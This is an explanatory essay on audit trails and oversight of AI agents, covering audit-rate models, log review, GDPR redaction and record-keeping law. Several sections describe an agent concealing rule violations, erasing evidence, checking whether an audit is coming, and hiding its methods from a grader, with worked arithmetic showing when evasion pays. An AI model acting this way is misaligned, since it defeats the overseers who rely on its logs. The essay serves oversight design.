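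Interrupting an agent also requires somebody to be watching it. It is reasonable to expect that of a programmer at a screen, but the wholesaler's agent may post invoices at night. On Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies build agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

A firm can still require approval for the few actions it cannot reverse. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million API tool calls, and Claude rated only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an accounts agent that made 1,000 calls a day would produce eight requests for approval, few enough for a clerk to consider each one properly. The share for accounts work may be higher, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, Claude judged each call on its own, and Anthropic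 often couldn't see what happened later in its customers' systems.

### What random audits do to an agent that can conceal

A trail might also prevent misconduct if the agent chooses its actions partly according to the risk of being caught. Economists have long argued that severe penalties allow an inspector to check rarely. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) reaches this result in a worked example, where the best audit rates fall as the penalty grows. The payoffs defined in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) imply that a false report doesn't pay if

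p(V + L) ≥ V + C(honest) − C(false),

where p is the chance of detection, V the gain from a false report that succeeds, L the loss if an audit exposes it, and the two C terms the costs of preparing each kind of report. (The formula printed in the paper has the signs of the two C terms reversed, which contradicts those payoffs.) If the costs are equal, V is 10 and L is 30, then p has to be at least 25%. Detection need not be certain, but in this formula p depends only on how intensively the auditor checks.

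Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, an October working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, let the agent reduce that chance. Their main assumptions are:

- The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it takes the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much to conceal, for example by rewriting a command history.
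- Concealment costs the agent something and makes an audit less likely to find the violation.
- The provider, meaning the company that writes the agent's training objective, commits in advance to a random audit and sets the rewards and penalties.
- The agent knows the odds of an audit and picks whatever gives it the best expected result.

An invented case, much simpler than their model, shows the mechanism. The accounts agent is supposed to stop when an invoice has no purchase order, but it earns credit for every posting. Breaking the rule gains it 5 points on some invoices and 10 on others. An audit that finds the violation costs it 40 points. For 4 points of effort, it can attach an unrelated purchase order, after which an audit finds only one violation in four. If q is the share of postings audited and g is the gain, the agent can expect

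- g − 40q from breaking the rule openly
- g − 4 − 10q from breaking it and concealing this
- 0 from following the rule.

| Postings audited | Invoices with a gain of 5 | Invoices with a gain of 10 | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Breaks the rule openly | Breaks the rule openly | 10% |
| 20% | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule and conceals it | 5% |
| 70% | Follows the rule | Follows the rule | No violations left |

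Doubling the audits from 10% to 20% prevents the violations that gain 5 points, but the agent starts hiding the others. With 100 invoices of each kind, violations fall from 200 to 100, while the number caught falls from 20 to 5. A manager who judged the agent by the number caught would think misconduct had fallen by three quarters when it had halved. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* similarly warns that a falling detection rate among the remaining violators doesn't mean the problem has gone away.

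Concealment can also hurt people outside the firm. If the agent attaches Marlow's purchase order to another supplier's bill, Marlow's own invoice may be rejected. Gans and Holden show that stronger auditing can increase the harm from an agent that keeps breaking the rules.

In general, to deter a violation, the audit rate has to satisfy

q ≥ (g − c) / (d × S)

for every available way of concealing it, where c is the cost of the concealment, d the chance that an audit still finds the violation, and S the penalty. For the 10-point invoices, the strictest case is (10 − 4) / (0.25 × 40), or 60%. A penalty of 400 would reduce this to 6%. The provider can make the penalty that large because it writes the objective, whereas an employer cannot fine a clerk more than the clerk owns. This is why Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent, provided that the evidence survives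 concealment and the agent cannot find out in advance which actions will be audited.

If the agent can erase the evidence completely, d is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it. The agent in the example loses 4 points by erasing, keeps 6, and avoids the penalty. Overseers must then deter it by making it lose more points for erasing or by making the violation less attractive. If the agent earned 7 points for stopping and reporting the missing purchase order, stopping would be better than breaking the rule and erasing the evidence. It would also be better than breaking the rule openly, as long as audits covered more than 7.5% of postings.

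A large penalty may also fail to deter an agent that can find out in advance whether an audit is coming. Suppose the agent can give up 1 point to learn whether somebody will audit a particular posting, and breaks the rule only when nobody will. Its expected gain is then 10(1 − q) − 1 points, which stays positive until audits cover 90% of postings. The penalty doesn't appear in this formula because the agent never incurs it.

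All of this is theoretical. Gans and Holden did not test any agents, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. They acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change how an AI agent ranks its actions. For example, a line in the prompt threatening the accounts agent with a loss of 400 points is a penalty in the model's sense only if training has made the agent act on such threats.

The wholesaler did not train its agent, so it can't set penalties of this kind. It can control the evidence, and the model gives it another reason to keep the log out of the agent's reach and to use records from outside the firm. It can easily keep the agent from acting on the draw by choosing each day's sample after the agent has finished.

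### The charge of false reassurance

An audit trail that nobody reads may do harm if it makes managers feel safer, and trails are likely to go unread because they contain so much material. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, adds that reviewers can struggle to work out what a group of agents did even when every log is legible, since no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. People at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries of internal agent sessions a week, according to Help Net Security's report on the Oxford and SaferAI analysis.

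A log's defects can also go unnoticed for a long time. A conference demonstration in August 2024 showed that file names were missing from Microsoft's Copilot log, yet the researcher whose report led to the fix found the problem by accident almost a year later. None of this directly shows that having a trail makes managers less careful. Testing that would require comparing similar teams with and without one.

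Reviewers can sample a trail instead of reading all of it. If the wholesaler's clerk checks a random 10% of postings against their invoices, the chance of picking at least one of the twelve postings that followed the false deposit rule is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. But the chance of picking the single £1,480 posting is 10%. Sampling is much better at finding repeated errors than isolated ones. An alert that compares every posted amount with its invoice would catch both kinds on the same day, though it detects only the type of error it was programmed to check for.

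Software that reads whole logs can look for a wider range of problems. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on logs of agents' runs that human reviewers had already labelled. With false alarms allowed on 5% of innocent runs, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking, where an agent cheats on how its task is scored, and around 80% of the sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do.

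When misconduct is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain misconduct that is as hard to detect as sandbagging. The software would flag 80 of them and miss 20. It would also flag 495 runs without misconduct, so about one flagged run in seven would be a real case. At five minutes per log, people would spend about 48 hours reading the 575 flagged logs, instead of 833 hours reading all 10,000.

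Hall and Thompson conclude that such software is a poor way to catch nearly every case but very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The estimate uses the software's two known error rates. In the example, the software flags 5.75% of all runs, so the true share is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 1%. The estimate is accurate only if the error rates measured on labelled logs also hold for the firm's own logs.

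AI models that review logs have some of the same weaknesses as people. When METR used AI to help reconstruct the Hugging Face attack, at a cost of roughly $400,000, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose log it was reading. Two of the models that Hall and Thompson tried, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to assess the logs at all. A firm should check for refusals so that it doesn't assume an unread log was reviewed and found to have no problems.

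The evidence therefore favours combining trails with alerts, sampling and automated reading, and having people look mainly at flagged cases. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* reports that sending only those cases to people improves detection. The wholesaler can test its own arrangement by occasionally posting a wrong amount to a dummy supplier and timing how long it takes someone to report it. If nobody does, the log is making the wholesaler feel safer than it is.

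### Whether logging changes what an agent does

*Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* found that agents that know they are being monitored are substantially harder to detect. This finding doesn't show whether monitoring makes agents behave better. The tests also included deliberate strategies for evading the monitor, so the results are weak evidence of how an ordinary accounts agent would behave after reading in its instructions that the firm keeps a log.

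Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the log may include it. An OpenAI study from early 2026 tested how well models can control what they write there. According to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, the researchers told 13 models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, while still solving the task. The models succeeded in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases, depending on the model. These low scores are mildly reassuring for anyone who reads such logs, but the models were following instructions, so the results don't show what they do when they know that somebody is watching. The models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the strongest.

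The Hugging Face attack is an example from outside a planned experiment. According to Gans and Holden, many agents already had the answers they needed but expected a check on how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Expecting oversight changed what the agents did, and much of the change was an effort to hide their methods. This is one incident with no comparison group, and the agents expected someone to examine their methods, which is more than routine logging.

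It is not yet known whether knowing about a log makes an agent commit fewer violations. Ojewale and colleagues list field experiments on whether the availability of audits changes behaviour as future work. The wholesaler could run a small version by giving the agent the same test invoices many times, mentioning the log in its instructions for half of the runs, and comparing how often it posts without a purchase order. The counts should come from the ledger rather than the agent's own reports, because an agent that knows about the log may also describe its work differently.

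## Deletion, privacy and legal duties to keep records

The log that lets an auditor settle Marlow's complaint also holds everything else that passed through the accounts agent that spring, which may include leaked passwords or an employee's bank details. The agent can also write something false about a person. Suppose that on 2 September it looks up Tom Hale, a self-employed courier who bills the wholesaler every week. It finds a news story about another man of the same name and adds a line to Hale's supplier file: "Convicted of fraud. Hold his invoices."

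Three invoices go unpaid before Hale complains on 18 September, learns the reason and asks the firm to remove the line. By then the line is in the agent's notes, their version history and the log of every session that read them. But an auditor who has to explain the missed payments needs to read that line.

### Correction and erasure under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected (Article 16) and, in certain cases, have data about them erased (Article 17). Britain has kept both articles in its own law, so they apply to the wholesaler. Only living people have these rights, so Hale and the employee whose bank details arrived by mistake have them, but Marlow Paper, as a company, does not.

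Under Article 17, which ISW Legal reproduces, a firm must erase data "without undue delay" once one of several grounds applies. For example, the firm may no longer need the data for the purpose it collected them for, or the person may have withdrawn consent. But the right has exceptions. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, it does not apply where somebody needs to use the data for:

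- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation, a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics
- legal claims.

Legal obligations and legal claims are the exceptions that most often bear on an agent's records. They would probably divide the wholesaler's records like this:

| Record | Reason to keep it | Likely treatment |
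|---|---|---|
| Hale's invoices and the ledger entries for them | Tax law requires business records | Keep until the tax period for records ends |
| The log of the Marlow error | Marlow may claim the unpaid balance | Keep until the claim is over |
| The employee's bank details | None | Remove at once |
| The false line about Hale | None in the notes, but Hale may bring a claim over the missed payments | Remove from the notes and restrict access to the copy in the log |

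The exceptions cover only data that the firm needs. One disputed payment is no reason to keep every other name in the same log.

Correction is harder to apply, because the log entry accurately records what the agent wrote, which was that Hale had been convicted, when he had not. Adding a correcting entry would still leave the accusation visible to anyone reading the log.

The nearest official guidance concerns blockchains, where entries are also hard to remove. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published a draft in 2025. As Perez-Taboada (2025) summarises it, operators should correct data by adding a new entry and leaving the old one unchanged, unless the correction requires deletion. In the final version of July 2026, the board also accepts that correction sometimes requires erasure. The law firm Slaughter and May complains in *EDPB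 finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* that the board did not consider what this means in practice.

A sensible way to choose a correction is to consider who will read the entry and what they will do with it. The agent reads Hale's supplier file before every payment, so adding a denial beneath the accusation would be a poor correction there. In a log that only two auditors can open, a linked correction may be enough while the dispute lasts.

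The EDPB's final *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) partly exclude chains that one organisation runs for itself, which seems to include the wholesaler's hash-chained log. The board still wants such an organisation to assess whether it needs the chain, and considers the guidelines' protective measures useful for any chain that holds personal data. It also rejects the excuse that the technology prevents compliance, so a firm that builds a log it cannot delete from remains responsible for what it puts there.

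### Removing the content and keeping the proof

Deleting a whole entry from a hash chain looks the same as tampering. Redaction avoids this if it leaves the entry's fingerprint in place. In the toy chain for the Marlow invoice, suppose the firm removes the amount from entry 2 but leaves its fingerprint, 720. An auditor can no longer recalculate 720, but can still use it to calculate entry 3's fingerprint, which is 339 as before. The rest of the chain still passes, but the auditor has to trust the firm about what the missing text was.

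The remaining fingerprint can give the content away if the entry is predictable apart from, say, an eight-digit bank account number. A computer that tests a million numbers a second would find the right one in under two minutes. Adding a long random number, r, to each entry's content prevents such guesses, as it does in a Merkle tree:

c(i) = H(r(i), content i)

h(i) = H(details i, c(i), h(i−1))

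The details are the time, the author and the type of action. To redact entry i, the firm deletes the content and r(i) but keeps c(i). The chain still passes verification, and nobody without r(i) can check guesses about the deleted content against c(i). Cryptographers call c(i) a commitment, and the EDPB lists commitments among its measures for protecting confidentiality.

Another method is to encrypt each entry with its own key and destroy the key when the content must be deleted. Agent Flight Recorder allows this because it uses a separate key for each event. Destroying a key makes every encrypted copy of the entry unreadable at once, including copies on write-once disks and in backups that nobody can edit. This works only if no copy of the key survives. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme for offline machines could not erase a single entry this way, because the trusted machine can derive every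 key again from the starting key.

Destroying an encryption key may not make the data permanently unreadable. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports the board's warning that even perfectly implemented encryption will eventually stop protecting data if the chain lasts indefinitely. An auditor without the key can learn no more from an encrypted entry than from a redacted one. The auditor also can't tell whether a key was lost by accident or destroyed on purpose unless the system that holds the keys logs each deletion.

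The firm can also keep the invoice's content out of the log from the start. It would store the invoice in an ordinary database, where it can delete it, and put only a hash in the log. The EDPB describes a version in which the hash depends on a secret key, so that outsiders cannot test guesses about the content. While the invoice exists, the auditor can check it against the log. After the firm deletes it, the auditor cannot recover the text from the hash, but can still check a copy that Marlow supplies if the firm has kept the key. An agent that can delete invoices from the database can therefore destroy evidence even if it cannot alter the log.

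It is also unsettled whether such a hash still counts as personal data. Slaughter and May regret that the guidelines do not include more detail on when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. The uncertainty matters most for a firm that publishes hashes on a public blockchain, because it cannot withdraw them if a court rules that they are personal data. The EDPB tells organisations to favour permissioned blockchains, where an authority decides who can take part, unless they have documented reasons for choosing another kind.

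Filtering removes personal data before the harness writes a log entry. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* calls this the only reliable time to remove it, because afterwards each person who opens the log creates a privacy concern. AWS also recommends immutable storage for compliance logs, so a name that the filter misses may have to stay there for years.

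But a filter destroys evidence before anyone knows whether it matters. In the attack on the Marlow notes, a forged invoice gave the agent a fraudster's bank account number. If the filter had replaced every account number with the words "bank account", the auditor could not have matched the number in the notes to the forged invoice. The filter could instead replace each number with a code made from a keyed hash, so the same number always produces the same code. The auditor could then match the codes without reading the number. The firm would still have to protect the codes as personal data, because anyone with the key could test numbers against them.

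### Redacting Hale's file

Anthropic's memory stores include a redaction function. By the time Hale complains on 18 September, his file has this history:

| Version | Date | Made by | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 May | An agent session | "Charge to delivery. Bills weekly." |
| 2 | 2 September | An agent session | The same, plus the accusation |
| 3 | 9 September | An agent session | The same as version 2, plus a new phone number |

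The clerk cannot redact version 3 right away, because the service does not allow redaction of a file's current version while the file exists. The clerk first has to save a version 4 without the accusation or delete the file, so someone has to decide what the agent will read next before any text is removed. The clerk then has to redact both version 2 and version 3, since each contains the full text of the file. If the agent had updated the file twenty times in September, the clerk would have twenty versions to redact.

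According to Anthropic's *Redact a Memory Version*, the service then sets four fields to null: the text, the file's path, its size and its SHA-256 fingerprint. It keeps the time and type of the change and who made it, and adds when the redaction took place and who carried it out. Clearing the path is useful because it may contain a person's name, as in "tom-hale". Clearing the fingerprint prevents anyone from using it to check guesses at the deleted text, but the auditor then cannot use the redacted version to confirm that an exported copy is genuine. The function removes all of a version's text, so the auditor loses the harmless lines along with the accusation.

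Redaction also leaves copies in the session logs. The agent handled Hale's invoices on 2, 9 and 16 September, so three logs probably contain the accusation. If the wholesaler had used dreaming to combine its notes in a new store, the accusation might be there too. Deleting the logs would remove their copies of the accusation, but also the best evidence of why the firm did not pay Hale.

The 30-day limit on old versions does not apply to the recent versions of a current file, and Anthropic does not say how many count as recent. A firm therefore cannot rely on version 2 expiring on 2 October to satisfy Hale, or on it still being available in December if he brings a claim. Anthropic advises customers who need a longer history to export it.

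For Hale's file, the best order would be to export the versions containing the accusation, lock the export for the possible claim, correct the file, and then redact. The locked copy needs its own deletion date because redacting the memory store does not affect exports.

### Who should hold the right to redact

The agent should not have permission to redact, for the same reasons that it should not be able to delete entries in its own log. In Anthropic's service, an agent changes its notes with file tools, while redaction is a separate request to the API, so the agent presumably cannot redact unless it can reach a credential that allows it. But the sample reply in Anthropic's reference page shows an agent session as the party that redacted a version of a note, so the format allows for redaction by an agent. A firm can test whether its agent can redact by having it try on a version in a dummy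 store.

The service can record a redaction under a person's account, an API key, a service account or a session. According to comments in Anthropic's software library, this attribution identifies who made a write, "not who is ultimately responsible". If three administrators share a key, the record identifies the key but not which of them used it. Anthropic also warns that the recorded identity may belong to an account that no longer exists. People who redact should therefore use their own accounts, and the firm should keep a list of who held each one.

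The redaction request has no field for a reason, so the firm needs a separate register of who asked for each redaction, who approved it and on what grounds. Its entries must not repeat the redacted content, and a description such as "False statement about a supplier, removed at his request" is enough.

The accusation harms Hale but also embarrasses the wholesaler, which could use a privacy request as an excuse to remove proof of a serious error. One person should therefore decide on the request and another carry it out, and neither should manage the agent. If the text may matter in a dispute, an outside party such as the wholesaler's accountant could hold the locked copy.

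When a record exposes a password, the firm should change the password immediately, since someone may already have copied it. The old password will then no longer work, so redacting it can wait for the normal approval.

### The EU AI Act's rules on logs

Privacy law pushes firms to delete records, but other laws require them to keep records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after its sale. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

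This summer the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that made the change, cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national supervision. An agent that only posts invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens couriers for hiring might.

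The standards matter because Article 12 leaves open which events are relevant. In 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were still developing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. The position paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging the usual events, such as inputs, outputs and tool calls, is not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. In Hale's case, a complete list of tool calls would show that the agent held his invoices, but not whether anyone was supposed to review the hold.

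The retention rule and the GDPR each contain an exception for the other. The GDPR lets a firm refuse erasure when it needs the data to meet a legal obligation, while the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the firm to keep logs for six months "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. A reasonable reading is that the firm must keep the log for six months but may include only the personal data the log needs. After that, it would need another reason to keep the names. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from a data protection consultancy, also treats six months as a baseline for retention schedules.

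AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. If the deployer of a high-risk system treated its agent's log as operational, it would delete the log at least three months too early. With a 90-day limit, the wholesaler would also have deleted the 3 March Marlow entries on 1 June, just as the complaint arrived.

Different parts of an entry can have different retention periods. The wholesaler could delete the full invoice text and any personal details after a year, but keep the amount, ledger number, rule and commitment for as long as tax law requires. The auditor could still find the swapped digits in an old posting, but could no longer read the invoice sentence that had misled the agent.

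### SEC Rule 17a-4

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies Rule 17a-4 to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or themselves. Those that kept electronic records once had to use write-once storage. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, and firms had to comply with the amended rule from 3 May 2023. According to the staff guide, SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a firm may now use a system that allows changes if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail with:

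- every modification and deletion of a record or part of one
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes a record
- the identity of the individual who did so, "if applicable"
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original.

A broker-dealer could therefore let an agent amend a record as long as the system kept the earlier text where the agent could not remove it. Overwriting the text without keeping a history would break the rule, and the Food and Drug Administration's rule for electronic records also forbids it.

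The word "individual" doesn't fit agents well. If an agent changes a client's record, no individual made the change, and a firm might conclude that the requirement doesn't apply. The staff guide doesn't discuss this case, but it would be safer to record the agent, its version and the person who authorised it to make that type of change.

WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the trail does not have to include each version of information that changes during the day with every purchase or sale. An agent could therefore enter a wrong position at 11:00 and correct it at 14:00, and only the agent's log would show either change. It also explains that the system must automatically verify the completeness and accuracy of its processes for storing records. A log like Jing's, which lost almost a third of its entries with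 eight writers, would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

### California's SB 524

California's SB 524 covers police reports that AI drafts from body-camera or car-camera footage, or from an officer's dictation. The governor approved it on 10 October 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 524*. Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, so this one probably took effect on 1 January 2026.

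The enacted text of *California SB 524*, in AGORA, requires a police report written fully or partly by AI to say so and to name the AI program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. For as long as the police agency keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used. The draft does not count as the officer's statement.

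A defence lawyer can use the first draft to see what changed before the officer signed. If the AI's draft says that a man "walked away" and the signed report says that he "fled", the lawyer can ask the officer about the change. But the law defines the first draft as the initial text produced solely by AI, and doesn't require the agency to keep later drafts. If the officer asked the AI for a second draft and "fled" first appeared there, the lawyer couldn't tell from the first draft and the signed report whether the AI or the officer wrote the word.

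According to LegiPlex, the bill as introduced required agencies to keep every draft created before the final report, and required the AI program to maintain the audit trail. The final law drops the requirement to keep every draft and makes the agency responsible for the audit trail. This makes it clearer who has to answer for a missing trail, but the lawyer loses the intermediate drafts that would show who introduced a word.

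### What the rules protect

| Rule | Original text | History of changes | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), from December 2027 | No general duty to keep it | A log of relevant events, for at least six months | Only the people who verify results in remote biometric identification |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, audit-trail option, in force | Recoverable for the whole retention period | Every modification and deletion, with exceptions during the day | The individual who made the change, if applicable |
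| SB 524, in force | The AI's first draft and the signed report | No duty to keep drafts in between | The person who used the AI and the officer who signed |

These provisions apply to the provider, the deployer, the broker-dealer or the police agency, and leave each to decide what an agent may create, append, amend or delete. That decision can determine whether it complies with the law. If a police drafting tool saves each new draft over the last, the agency breaks SB 524 the first time an officer asks for a rewrite. A deployer whose agent can clear old logs to free disk space could fail to keep them for the required six months without anyone deciding to delete them.
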